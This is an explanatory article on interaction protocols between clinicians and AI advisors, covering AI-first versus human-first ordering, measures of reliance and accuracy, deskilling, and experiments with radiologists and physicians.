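# How interaction protocols between people and AI advisors affect reliance, accuracy and skill

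## What is an interaction protocol between a person and an AI advisor?

An interaction protocol is the set of rules that determines when a person consults an AI system, what the system shows, and how the final decision is made. A radiologist who reads scans beside a program that marks suspicious areas is following one, even if nobody wrote it down. Researchers compare protocols because the same person and the same AI can be more or less accurate under different rules, and because the rules may also affect how well the person does the job without the AI. Much of this research comes from medicine.

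### One X-ray under five protocols

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department must decide whether an X-ray of a wrist shows a fracture. The bone has a hairline fracture that the doctor would miss when reading the X-ray alone, but that an AI system for reading such images would flag.

Without AI, the doctor looks for a fracture, decides there isn't one, and the patient goes home. The decision changes only if the doctor reconsiders it.

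Under an AI-first protocol, the doctor sees the X-ray and the AI's answer together, perhaps with a box around the suspicious spot and a confidence score. She then gives a single answer. She may look inside the box, find the thin line and answer "fracture", or she may decide that the box surrounds a harmless shadow. Either way, nobody can tell how the AI influenced her first reading, because nobody knows what she would have answered without it.

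In a human-first protocol, a clinician records her own answer, such as "no fracture", before seeing the AI's. She then keeps her answer or changes it. This is the one point where her decision can change, and the hospital has a record of her answer before and after it.

In a tie-breaker protocol, the doctor records her reading and the AI analyzes the same X-ray separately. She never sees the AI's answer, so she can't revise hers in response. If the two answers match, that answer stands. Here they differ, so a second doctor reads the X-ray and gives the final answer. (On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote among three, in which the third vote settles any split.)

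Under full replacement the AI's answer is the decision, and no doctor reads the image.

Suppose instead that the bone is intact and the doctor reads the image correctly, but the AI flags a fracture. Replacement leads to a cast on a healthy wrist, while a doctor working without AI gets the case right. The outcome depends on whether the doctor rejects the AI's wrong answer under AI-first and human-first, and on the second doctor under the tie-breaker. A single case is not enough to rank the protocols, because their ranking depends on how often the doctor and the AI each go wrong, whether they go wrong on the same images, and how well the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

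Another arrangement is delegation, in which a rule sends each wrist X-ray either to the AI or to a doctor, and whichever receives it decides alone. Each X-ray is therefore handled as it would be if the AI had replaced the doctor or if there were no AI. Delegation differs from those arrangements only across many X-rays, where the result depends heavily on how well the rule sorts them.

### What a protocol fixes

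*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction protocol as an integrated set of rules for whether and how people interact with AI tools in a decision task. The definition covers who may use the system and for which tasks, as well as the order of events on the screen.

In the wrist case, the most obvious choice is when the doctor sees the AI's answer, which can be with the image, after giving their own answer, or never. Another choice is what the AI provides. It can give a verdict, with or without a confidence score and an explanation. It can supply evidence, such as earlier X-rays that resemble this one, and leave the verdict to the doctor. It can also give nothing on images where its answers are unreliable. The protocol also determines who makes the final decision, which may be the first doctor, a second doctor or the software.

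Accountability is the choice that designers can most easily leave vague. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found a common expectation that the person stays in control and bears responsibility for the final decision. That fits AI-first and human-first well, since one doctor gives the final answer in both. It fits the tie-breaker less well, because the first doctor may never learn that a colleague overruled her, and the colleague saw the case only because her answer differed from the software's. Under replacement there is no reader to hold responsible, so responsibility has to rest with whoever put the system in place or supervises it. A hospital that adopts the tie-breaker or replacement needs to decide who is responsible before an error occurs.

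Cabitza and colleagues sort protocols into five classes. They took four of the names from James Pierce's framework in design studies, which describes ways to limit, move or remove people's interaction with a technology. Pierce did not have decision support in mind, but they borrowed his terms because he treats keeping people away from a technology as a legitimate design choice. They added the fifth name, "traditional", for the ordinary arrangement in which the person sees the case and the advice together.

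| Class | Plain name | Who gives the final answer | Human judgments for 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure | No AI | The doctor | 100 |
| Traditional | AI-first, or concurrent | The doctor, after seeing the AI's answer | 100 |
| Inhibition | Human-first, or sequential (its simplest form) | The doctor, after a recorded first answer | 200 |
| Displacement | Tie-breaker | The first doctor if the AI's answer matches, otherwise a second doctor | 130, if the two match on 70 |
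| Replacement | Full replacement | The AI | 0 |

The last column applies the counting rule that Cabitza and colleagues give for each class. For the tie-breaker, each disagreement between the doctor and the AI adds one reading by a second reader, so 100 images could require anywhere from 0 to 100 extra readings. The rule probably overstates the workload of human-first, because it counts a glance at the AI's answer as a fresh reading of the image.

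Two of the classes include more than their names suggest. Inhibition covers any design that puts deliberate friction between a person and an AI's advice, including systems that sometimes withhold an answer. Human-first is only the simplest of these designs, so an experiment on it does not test inhibition as a whole. Displacement includes versions in which the second doctor's finding goes back to the first, or in which the two discuss the case.

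### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance is the degree to which a person's final decisions follow the AI's advice. If the doctor's final answer matches the AI's on 90 X-rays out of 100, her reliance is high. Reliance is a behavior, and Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow its advice when no colleague is available to ask.

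Whether high reliance is good depends on the advice. Overreliance means following incorrect advice, as when the AI flags a fracture in a healthy wrist and the doctor orders a cast. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when she dismisses the box the AI draws around a real hairline fracture. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which requires discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart. A general willingness to accept advice is not enough, because a doctor who accepts everything never underrelies but also repeats all of the AI's mistakes.

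Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. It refers to errors that a machine's incorrect advice leads people to make, often because they believe the machine is more accurate than they are. Suppose the doctor has correctly written "no fracture", then sees the AI's answer of "fracture" and changes hers without finding anything new in the image. She has made an error that she would not have made alone.

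Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgment to stay close to an answer already seen or given. For example, a doctor who would have estimated a child's skeletal age at nine years from a hand X-ray may settle on ten if she first sees an AI's estimate of eleven. Under a human-first protocol, she gives her own estimate before seeing the AI's. Her estimate of nine can then become the anchor, so she moves too little toward eleven even when the AI's estimate is good. Changing the order therefore changes which answer is the anchor, but does not by itself remove anchoring.

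Complementarity is a demanding standard because the pair must be more accurate than the better of its two members. Suppose the doctor alone is right on 80 X-rays out of 100 and the AI alone on 85. If they are right on 90 together, they show complementarity. If they are right on 83, the AI has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have made fewer errors by using the AI's answers directly.

Deskilling is a fall in a person's unaided performance caused by working with an AI, so it can be measured only when the person works without the AI. Suppose a doctor got 80 out of 100 images right before the system arrived, and a year later gets 74 right without it on equally hard images. The doctor has been deskilled if working with the AI caused the drop. Cabitza and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include impaired learning and the stress of working with technology. The narrower definition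 has the advantage that a test can detect the fall in performance. It leaves out trainees who never learn to read X-rays, which is a related problem with a different remedy.

### Where the ideas come from

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before AI systems gave medical advice. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and treated the operator's role as varying with the degree of automation. The idea of levels of automation, a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, grew from this work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They also warned that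 automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

The scale runs from no AI to full replacement, but it is less useful for distinguishing the protocols in between. AI-first and human-first protocols can sit at the same level, since in both the machine recommends and the person decides. They differ in sequence, which the scale doesn't capture because it measures how much the machine does.

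Sequence also matters a good deal in a separate line of research, the psychology of advice. In its standard experiment, an advisor offers an opinion and a judge makes the decision. Researchers commonly trace this set-up to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). In the usual version, the judge estimates some quantity, sees the advisor's estimate, and may then revise. If the judge puts the distance between two cities at 400 kilometers and an equally well-informed advisor puts it at 500, a sensible revision is about 450, because averaging independent estimates tends to cancel their errors. Judges typically move only to about 430 or 440. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) named this habit egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people can see the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind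 anyone else's.

A human-first protocol is this experiment with an AI as the advisor, and research on AI advice has adopted the design, as Raees and Papangelis describe. The findings of the older studies do not carry over directly. Those studies mostly used numerical estimates, where a judge can move part of the way toward the advice, whereas the doctor with the wrist X-ray must either keep the original answer or switch. They also found that people usually underrely on advice, while much of the worry about AI concerns overreliance. Both can occur together, because a person can give advice too little weight on average and still accept it in the cases where it is wrong.

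The classic statement of the worry about skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, began with the designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, above all watching the system and taking over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of watching may overshoot back and forth as an inexperienced operator does. Operators are also likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running.

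Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades as well as dexterity, because people retrieve what they use often and come to understand a process only by using it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant had once run it by hand, so they relied on skills that their successors would never have a chance to build. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

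Bainbridge wrote mainly about operators who supervise a machine, and a doctor who looks at every X-ray beside an AI's answer is doing more than that. But Bainbridge also addressed advice directly, writing that an operator who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". This argument is based on how skills work in general, and only measurement can show whether it holds for a given profession using a given AI.

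### Why accuracy today and skill next year can pull apart

A protocol's accuracy is measured on the final answers, which are reached with the AI present. A person's skill depends on making judgments and finding out whether they were right. A rule can therefore improve the answers by taking judgments away from the person, but this leaves them with less practice.

Suppose an AI reads 95 out of 100 X-rays correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. A hospital that tells the doctor to accept every AI answer gets 95 right from the first day. If the doctor's unaided score then falls to 70 over the year, the hospital's score stays at 95, so nobody has a reason to check the doctor's skill. The hospital discovers the loss when the system goes down, or when a new scanner produces images that the AI handles badly. The loss may do harm earlier under any protocol that relies on the doctor to catch the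 AI's errors, because spotting a wrong answer about an X-ray takes much the same skill as reading the X-ray.

Under a human-first protocol, the doctor commits to her own answer on every image before seeing the AI's, so she keeps practicing. This takes extra time, and if she clings to her first answers, she will reject some correct advice. The protocol can still be worthwhile even in the short run, because seeing the AI's answer right after her own attempt gives her feedback, though that feedback is wrong whenever the AI is.

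Cabitza and colleagues recommend using the risk of deskilling to choose between protocols with similar accuracy, and they would accept slightly lower accuracy from an inhibition protocol for that reason. Their risk ratings are general expectations about each class of protocol, which they describe as deliberately qualitative. They did not measure anyone's skill over time, and few others have. In *AI as Teammate or Tool*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent work on AI decision support and found that most of the interface studies they covered ran for a single session, which is too short to show how working with the AI changes a doctor's accuracy without it.

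## How are reliance and its effect on accuracy measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by recording a person's answer before and after the AI's advice, then looking at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The most important rates are how often people take the advice when it is right and how often they take it when it is wrong. These rates, together with the accuracy of the person and the AI on their own, determine how accurate the final decisions are.

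### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Suppose a doctor reads a wrist X-ray to answer a yes-or-no question under a human-first protocol, and her first answer differs from the AI's. Exactly one of them is right, and she can switch or keep her answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She takes right advice |
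| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She refuses right advice (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She takes wrong advice (overreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She refuses wrong advice |

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use these outcomes, taken from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people take when their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they refuse when their first answer was right. A doctor who never changes her answer scores 0 for relative AI reliance and 1 for relative self-reliance, and a doctor who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 and 0, so researchers need both rates.

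Cases in which the first answer and the advice match don't show whether the person relied on the advice. If the doctor and the AI both answered "fracture" and she sticks to it, she may have weighed the advice or ignored it. The four outcomes also leave out cases in which the person and the AI give different wrong answers, which can happen when a question has more than two possible answers. In von Felten's experiment, people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, so someone could start with a cold and see the AI suggest dengue when the patient had influenza.

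For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a doctor estimates a child's skeletal age at nine years, sees an AI's estimate of eleven and settles on nine and a half, the weight is 0.25. The weight measures how far she moved, but not whether she should have moved.

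### Reliance without a first answer

An AI-first protocol leaves no first answer to compare with the final one, so researchers have to infer reliance by other means.

One solution is a control group that works without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. Suppose the AI correctly flags a fracture in an X-ray. Of 100 doctors working without AI, 40 miss the fracture, and of another 100 who see the AI's answer, 25 miss it. The advice could have corrected 40 answers and corrected about 15, so the estimated rate of taking correct advice on this image is 15/40, or 38%.

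That estimate describes a group rather than any one doctor, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. It also requires a choice about how to score cases where every unaided person already agreed with the AI, since there was nobody to persuade. Berger and colleagues enter a rate of zero for these cases, which lowers the average.

Researchers can also have the same people judge the same cases twice. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 colonoscopy videos without diagnostic advice, then diagnosed them again with it at least two weeks later. But doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, so some of the changes would have happened without the advice.

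Recording a first answer avoids these problems but changes the protocol. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who give one may anchor on it. An experiment that records first answers therefore measures reliance under a human-first protocol, and its result may not hold in a hospital that uses an AI-first protocol.

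### How reliance turns into accuracy

For a person who answers first and then sees the advice, Berger and colleagues give this formula:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

Here pH is the person's accuracy alone and pAI is the AI's. Among cases where the two disagree, the hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that the person takes, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the person takes. HR equals relative AI reliance, and FAR equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. The three terms cover the cases that both get right, the right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice, and the errors that right advice corrects. The formula assumes a yes-or-no question, independent errors, and a person who never abandons an answer that the AI shares.

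Suppose a doctor who reads 76% of X-rays correctly judges 1,000 images with an AI that reads 80% correctly. Suppose also that HR is 34% and FAR is 20%, the averages Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

The doctor and the AI are both right on 608 images. On another 48 both are wrong, and those errors stand because nothing prompts her to reconsider. They disagree on the other 344. In 192 of these she is wrong and the AI is right, and she corrects 34% of her errors, or 65. In the other 152 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she switches to the wrong answer in 20% of them, or 30. She starts with 760 right answers and ends with 760 + 65 − 30 = 795, or 79.5%. That is 3.5 percentage points better than she does alone, but just below the AI's own 80%. If she had sided with the right answer in every disagreement, she would have reached 95.2%.

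In practice, the doctor's and the software's errors often overlap, because an image that is hard for one may be hard for the other. If both were wrong on 120 images instead of 48, with everything else unchanged, the doctor would have only 120 correctable errors, and her final accuracy would be 78.5%.

### Discrimination and the readiness to accept advice

The two rates reflect both a person's judgment of the advice and their general willingness to take it. Berger and colleagues separate judgment from willingness with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise.

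Suppose that whenever the AI contradicts the doctor, she judges how plausible its answer is and takes the advice if the plausibility passes some threshold. Right advice seems more plausible on average than wrong advice, but the two overlap a lot. Her discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice. Her bias, c, is the position of the threshold. A positive c means she tends to reject advice, whether right or wrong, and a negative c means she tends to accept it.

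Both numbers follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. The doctor's d′ is therefore 0.43, which means she is somewhat better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. Her c is 0.63, which means she is reluctant to take advice whether it is right or wrong.

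Now keep her discrimination fixed at 0.43 and change only the threshold.

| Readiness to accept advice | HR | FAR | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 760 |
| Reluctant (c = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | 65 | 30 | 795 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 112 | 63 | 809 |
| Ready (c = −0.54) | 78% | 63% | 149 | 96 | 813 |
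| Always accepts | 100% | 100% | 192 | 152 | 800 |

The doctor gains up to 18 right answers without becoming any better at judging advice. The AI is more accurate than she is, so its advice could correct more of her errors (192) than it could replace right answers with wrong ones (152). Even if she settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, she would get 780 right answers on average, 20 more than she gets alone. If she were more accurate than the AI, tossing a coin would lower her accuracy.

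A protocol can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more compliant, but compliance is risky if the AI gets worse. Suppose a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy to 60% while each doctor's HR and FAR stay the same. The reluctant doctor would then be right on about 75% of the images, and the ready one on about 68%.

### How much people rely, and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI-first decisions, where the person may not have given a first answer. They start from adherence, the share of the AI's recommendations that the final decisions follow. Suppose an AI is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no cases and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. If those seven are the right ones, the person overrides the three wrong ones and is right every time. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and only four right ones, accuracy is 40%.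 Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same AI and the same adherence.

Someone who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones would follow 70% of each, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. In general, with A for adherence, such a person can expect

accuracy = A·pAI + (1 − A)·(1 − pAI)

If a person can't tell the AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, their expected accuracy rises steadily with adherence as long as the AI is right more than half the time, but it never exceeds the AI's own accuracy. Too little adherence also rules out complementarity, however good the person's judgment. To beat an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person has to follow more than 40% of its recommendations. To beat one that is right 90% of the time, they have to follow more than 80%.

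Schoeffer and colleagues then score the quality of reliance, Q, by where a person's accuracy falls within the range possible at their level of adherence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They illustrate this with two hypothetical kinds of explanation that would look equally good to an experimenter who measured only accuracy. Each raises accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One kind lowers adherence from 50% to 30% and raises Q to 1, because people now follow only right recommendations. The other raises adherence to 90% and lowers Q to 0, because every recommendation that people still override is right.

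In one reanalyzed experiment, people followed 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. They overrode right recommendations in 10% of all cases and wrong ones in only 4%, so they were less accurate than the AI alone.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

People may score low because they judged the advice badly or because they had no information to judge it by. To distinguish these explanations, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate how well a perfectly rational decision-maker could have done with the same information. They define reliance as the probability that a person's final answer matches the AI's, given that their initial answer differed from it.

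Their baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. For the doctor above, it is 80%, from always following the AI. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case, both answers and any explanation, and each time picks the answer more likely to be right. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

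Researchers can split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. Reliance loss comes from taking advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from taking it in the wrong cases. To separate the two losses, they calculate the score of a rational decision-maker who must accept advice exactly as often as the person did but chooses the best cases for it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every X-ray contains enough information to settle a disagreement. The benchmark is then 952 right answers out of 1,000. The doctor took the AI's advice 95 times and got 795 answers right. If she had taken it equally often but only when it was right, she would have got 855. So she lost 97 right answers by taking advice too rarely and 60 by taking it in the wrong cases.

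The benchmark is hard to estimate in practice. Almost every case in an experiment is unique, so a calculation that treats the observed cases as the full population overestimates how well a rational decision-maker would do. Guo and colleagues use that calculation as an upper bound and group similar cases together to get a lower bound.

Their reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why the split matters. People answered questions from the law school admission test with advice from an AI, and explanations of the advice didn't make them more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggested overreliance as the reason. Guo and colleagues found that people did take advice more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from taking advice on the wrong questions, so telling people to be more careful in general would probably not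 have helped much.

The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. When Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Even a rational decision-maker who had the AI's predictions would have gained little from also consulting these people.

### Why agreement is not influence

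Adherence counts how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that such measures capture agreement rather than influence, because the person may have agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. The doctor's final answers match the AI's on 751 of the 1,000 X-rays, but her first answers already matched on 656, so the advice changed her answer on only 95.

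The quality score Q has the same weakness. A doctor who never looked at the AI's answers would still match 656 of them and be right on 760 images, for a Q of 0.76. Unless the doctor also answers before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell skill at judging advice from skill at reading X-rays.

Campagner and colleagues propose an influence index, which is how much people agree with the AI after seeing its advice minus how much they agreed before. Both figures are corrected for matches expected by chance. They applied the index to four sets of medical decisions, all made under human-first protocols. Seven orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays and 12 radiologists looking for knee injuries on MRI scans agreed with the AI about equally often in the end, on 72% and 71% of cases. But the orthopedists had changed 24% of their answers, and the radiologists only 6%. The influence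 index was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the MRI scans.

The contrast is probably real, but the figures are not very reliable. The X-ray study used only 12 images. For the MRI readers, the overall index of zero is hard to reconcile with the subgroup values the paper lists, which are all positive, from 0.03 to 0.18. The small share of changed answers is better evidence that the AI had little influence on the radiologists.

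The influence index also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so an AI whose wrong answers persuaded many doctors would score high. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a score for appropriate reliance, which extends the four outcomes to eight by including cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. If both were right, the case counts in the doctor's favor when her confidence rises after she sees the advice. If both were wrong and she keeps her answer, the case counts in her favor when her confidence falls. This score uses some information from cases that other measures discard, but it can be unfair to good doctors. A doctor who was right and already certain can't become more confident, so the case lowers her score.

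### Competing definitions and the missing test of skill

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten measured reliance by whether the final answer followed right or wrong advice, ten used the four outcomes, and two used a framework that also covers cases of initial agreement. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. The example below applies four definitions of overreliance to the same doctor and her 1,000 X-rays.

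| What counts as overreliance | Result for the doctor |
|---|---|
| A final answer that matches wrong advice | 78 of 200 pieces of wrong advice, or 39% |
| Giving up a right first answer for wrong advice (von Felten and colleagues) | 30 of 152, or 20% |
| Adherence higher than the AI's accuracy (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 75% against 80%, so she underrelies |
| Taking advice in more disagreements than a rational decision-maker would (Guo and colleagues) | 28% against 56%, so she underrelies |

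The 39% includes the 48 images on which she and the AI independently made the same mistake, so the advice did no harm there. A claim that a design "reduces overreliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters defined overreliance.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices, often crowd workers, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. Rates like HR and FAR may be quite different for an experienced specialist with a patient waiting.

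None of these measures tests for deskilling, which is their biggest gap for studying skill. In the accuracy formula, deskilling is a fall in pH. If a year of work with the AI lowered the doctor's unaided accuracy from 76% to 70% but left both reliance rates, HR and FAR, unchanged, her final accuracy would drop from 79.5% to 75.4%. Detecting the loss of skill takes repeated unaided tests, preferably with a comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments score each interaction separately, and that researchers have barely explored how reliance develops over time.

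A human-first protocol records an answer before the advice on every case, but these answers are not the same as a person's performance when the AI is switched off. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated advice could influence the answers people gave before they saw the next advice. A doctor who expects the AI to catch her mistakes may also look less carefully the first time. Her first answers are still a useful warning sign if they get worse.

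## Should the person or the AI answer first?

Neither order is more accurate in every experiment. In most direct comparisons with medical experts, AI-first did as well as human-first or better, but the largest gap comes from an experiment with no check that its two groups were equally skilled. Human-first did better in at least one experiment with physicians. The order also affects how often people change their minds and, when the advisor is a language model, what the AI answers.

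### The case for each order

The first argument for human-first is that it keeps the person from anchoring on the AI's answer. A doctor who sees "fracture" beside a wrist X-ray may look for a fracture and stop once she finds a possible one. If she has to answer first, she examines the whole image without that cue, and her answer is a second, independent piece of evidence. When it differs from the AI's, she and the hospital both know that the case needs another look. Under AI-first, the disagreement may never surface, because the AI's answer can influence her before she forms her own view. Requiring a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, because she has to think about the case before she can take the advice.

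The argument for having the AI answer first is that people also anchor on their own answers. Once the doctor has written "no fracture", changing it means admitting a mistake and reopening a finished task. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) links people's reluctance to change their answers to older research on sunk costs, confirmation bias and the effort of returning to interrupted work. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first, she can check it while she is still reading the image. She also answers once instead of twice, which should save time.

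Both arguments imply that final answers will be closer to the AI's when the AI answers first. They differ on whether this is good, which depends partly on how often the AI is right.

### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested the prediction with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. For every X-ray, eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the image, while the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

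The AI-first group followed the AI more. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in that group marked it present 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the human-first group. The best evidence that the flag itself influenced them comes from findings close to the 60% threshold, which had almost the same scores but were flagged only if they were above it. Crossing the threshold raised the share marked present from 20% to 48% in the AI-first group and from 25% to 40% in the human-first group. The difference between the groups nearly disappeared for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because radiologists were more careful with them.

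The human-first group hardly used the AI. Its eight members made 10,560 judgments and revised 70 of them. They changed only about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted.

Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first, while the AI scored 94%. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also did a more useful analysis, which separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They did this for the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain.

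| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

AI-first gained two points in the first situation and lost four in the second. On these figures, it does better overall if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. This estimate is rough because the differences are about as large as their margins of error, but it shows why an accurate AI can make AI-first look better even though people are no better at judging its advice.

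Having the AI answer first did not save time. The median radiologist spent 152 seconds per image under AI-first and 139 under human-first, and the averages were nearly equal. The human-first group often spent little time on the AI's answers, which may be why the extra step added so little time. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the AI-first group, and were more likely to say it slowed them down.

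The experiment also weakens one argument for having the person answer first, because recording a first answer makes disagreement with the AI visible but doesn't make people act on it. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group said they would ask a colleague in 11% of cases and the human-first group in 6%. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these rates depend heavily on a few people.

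### Knee scans and heart tracings

The strongest published results for having the AI answer first come from two experiments in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). In both, the researchers simulated the AI with answers they had prepared in advance.

In the first experiment, 12 Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans, with AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, each of them used both orders, with 120 scans per order. Half of the scans in each order came with an explanation, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the AI's advice. The radiologists were significantly more accurate overall when the AI answered first. The table gives the average accuracy of all 12, calculated from separate figures for the eight more experienced and four less experienced radiologists.

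| | Advice only | Advice with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 84% | 85% |
| Human-first | 85% | 78% |

AI-first's whole advantage comes from the scans with heat maps. Without them, human-first did slightly better. The 78% is also below the 80% the radiologists scored in their first answers, before seeing any advice. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the heat maps made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. This may be part of the explanation, but the AI changed only about one decision in 20, and it is hard to get a seven-point gap from so few changes. If every radiologist saw the same 60 scans in each condition, which is unclear from the paper, the scans in one condition may have been harder.

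In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The simulated AI was right on 70% of them. This time the researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to answer first and 23 to see the AI's diagnosis first. Among those who answered first, novices scored 63% and experts 68% with advice but no explanation. Among those who saw the AI's diagnosis first, novices scored 83% and experts 82%.

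There is reason to doubt a gap this large. Novices in the human-first group got 45% right before they saw the advice. If the AI-first novices were equally skilled and their errors were independent of the AI's, both they and the AI would be wrong on 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5%, of the ECGs, and at least one of them would be right on the other 83.5%. To score 83%, the novices would have had to pick the right answer almost every time they and the AI disagreed. Berger and colleagues found nothing close to that level of judgment in the ten datasets they analyzed.

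The AI-first group may have been more skilled to begin with, or an early suggestion may have helped them notice more in the tracing. Nobody can tell which, because the researchers never measured that group's accuracy without the AI.

Cabitza and colleagues offer a different account, in which readers who see the AI's answer first treat it as a first hunch and reason about it carefully, while readers who answer first defend their own hunch. Their data don't test this, and they still recommend having doctors answer first at the start of a project and at regular intervals, because the recorded first answers can show whether doctors are losing skill.

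### A randomized trial with a language model

The AI in these experiments gave short verdicts on images or tracings. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that could discuss a case. The researchers gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyze a case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

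In the AI-first arm, 27 clinicians pasted the case into the system and read its diagnoses before writing their own. In the AI-second arm, 43 clinicians first answered with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which arm it came from. The percentages below are shares of the available points, not the share of diagnoses that were right.

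| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources, no AI | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

People did better with either order than with the usual resources. AI-first did 3.0 points better than AI-second (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

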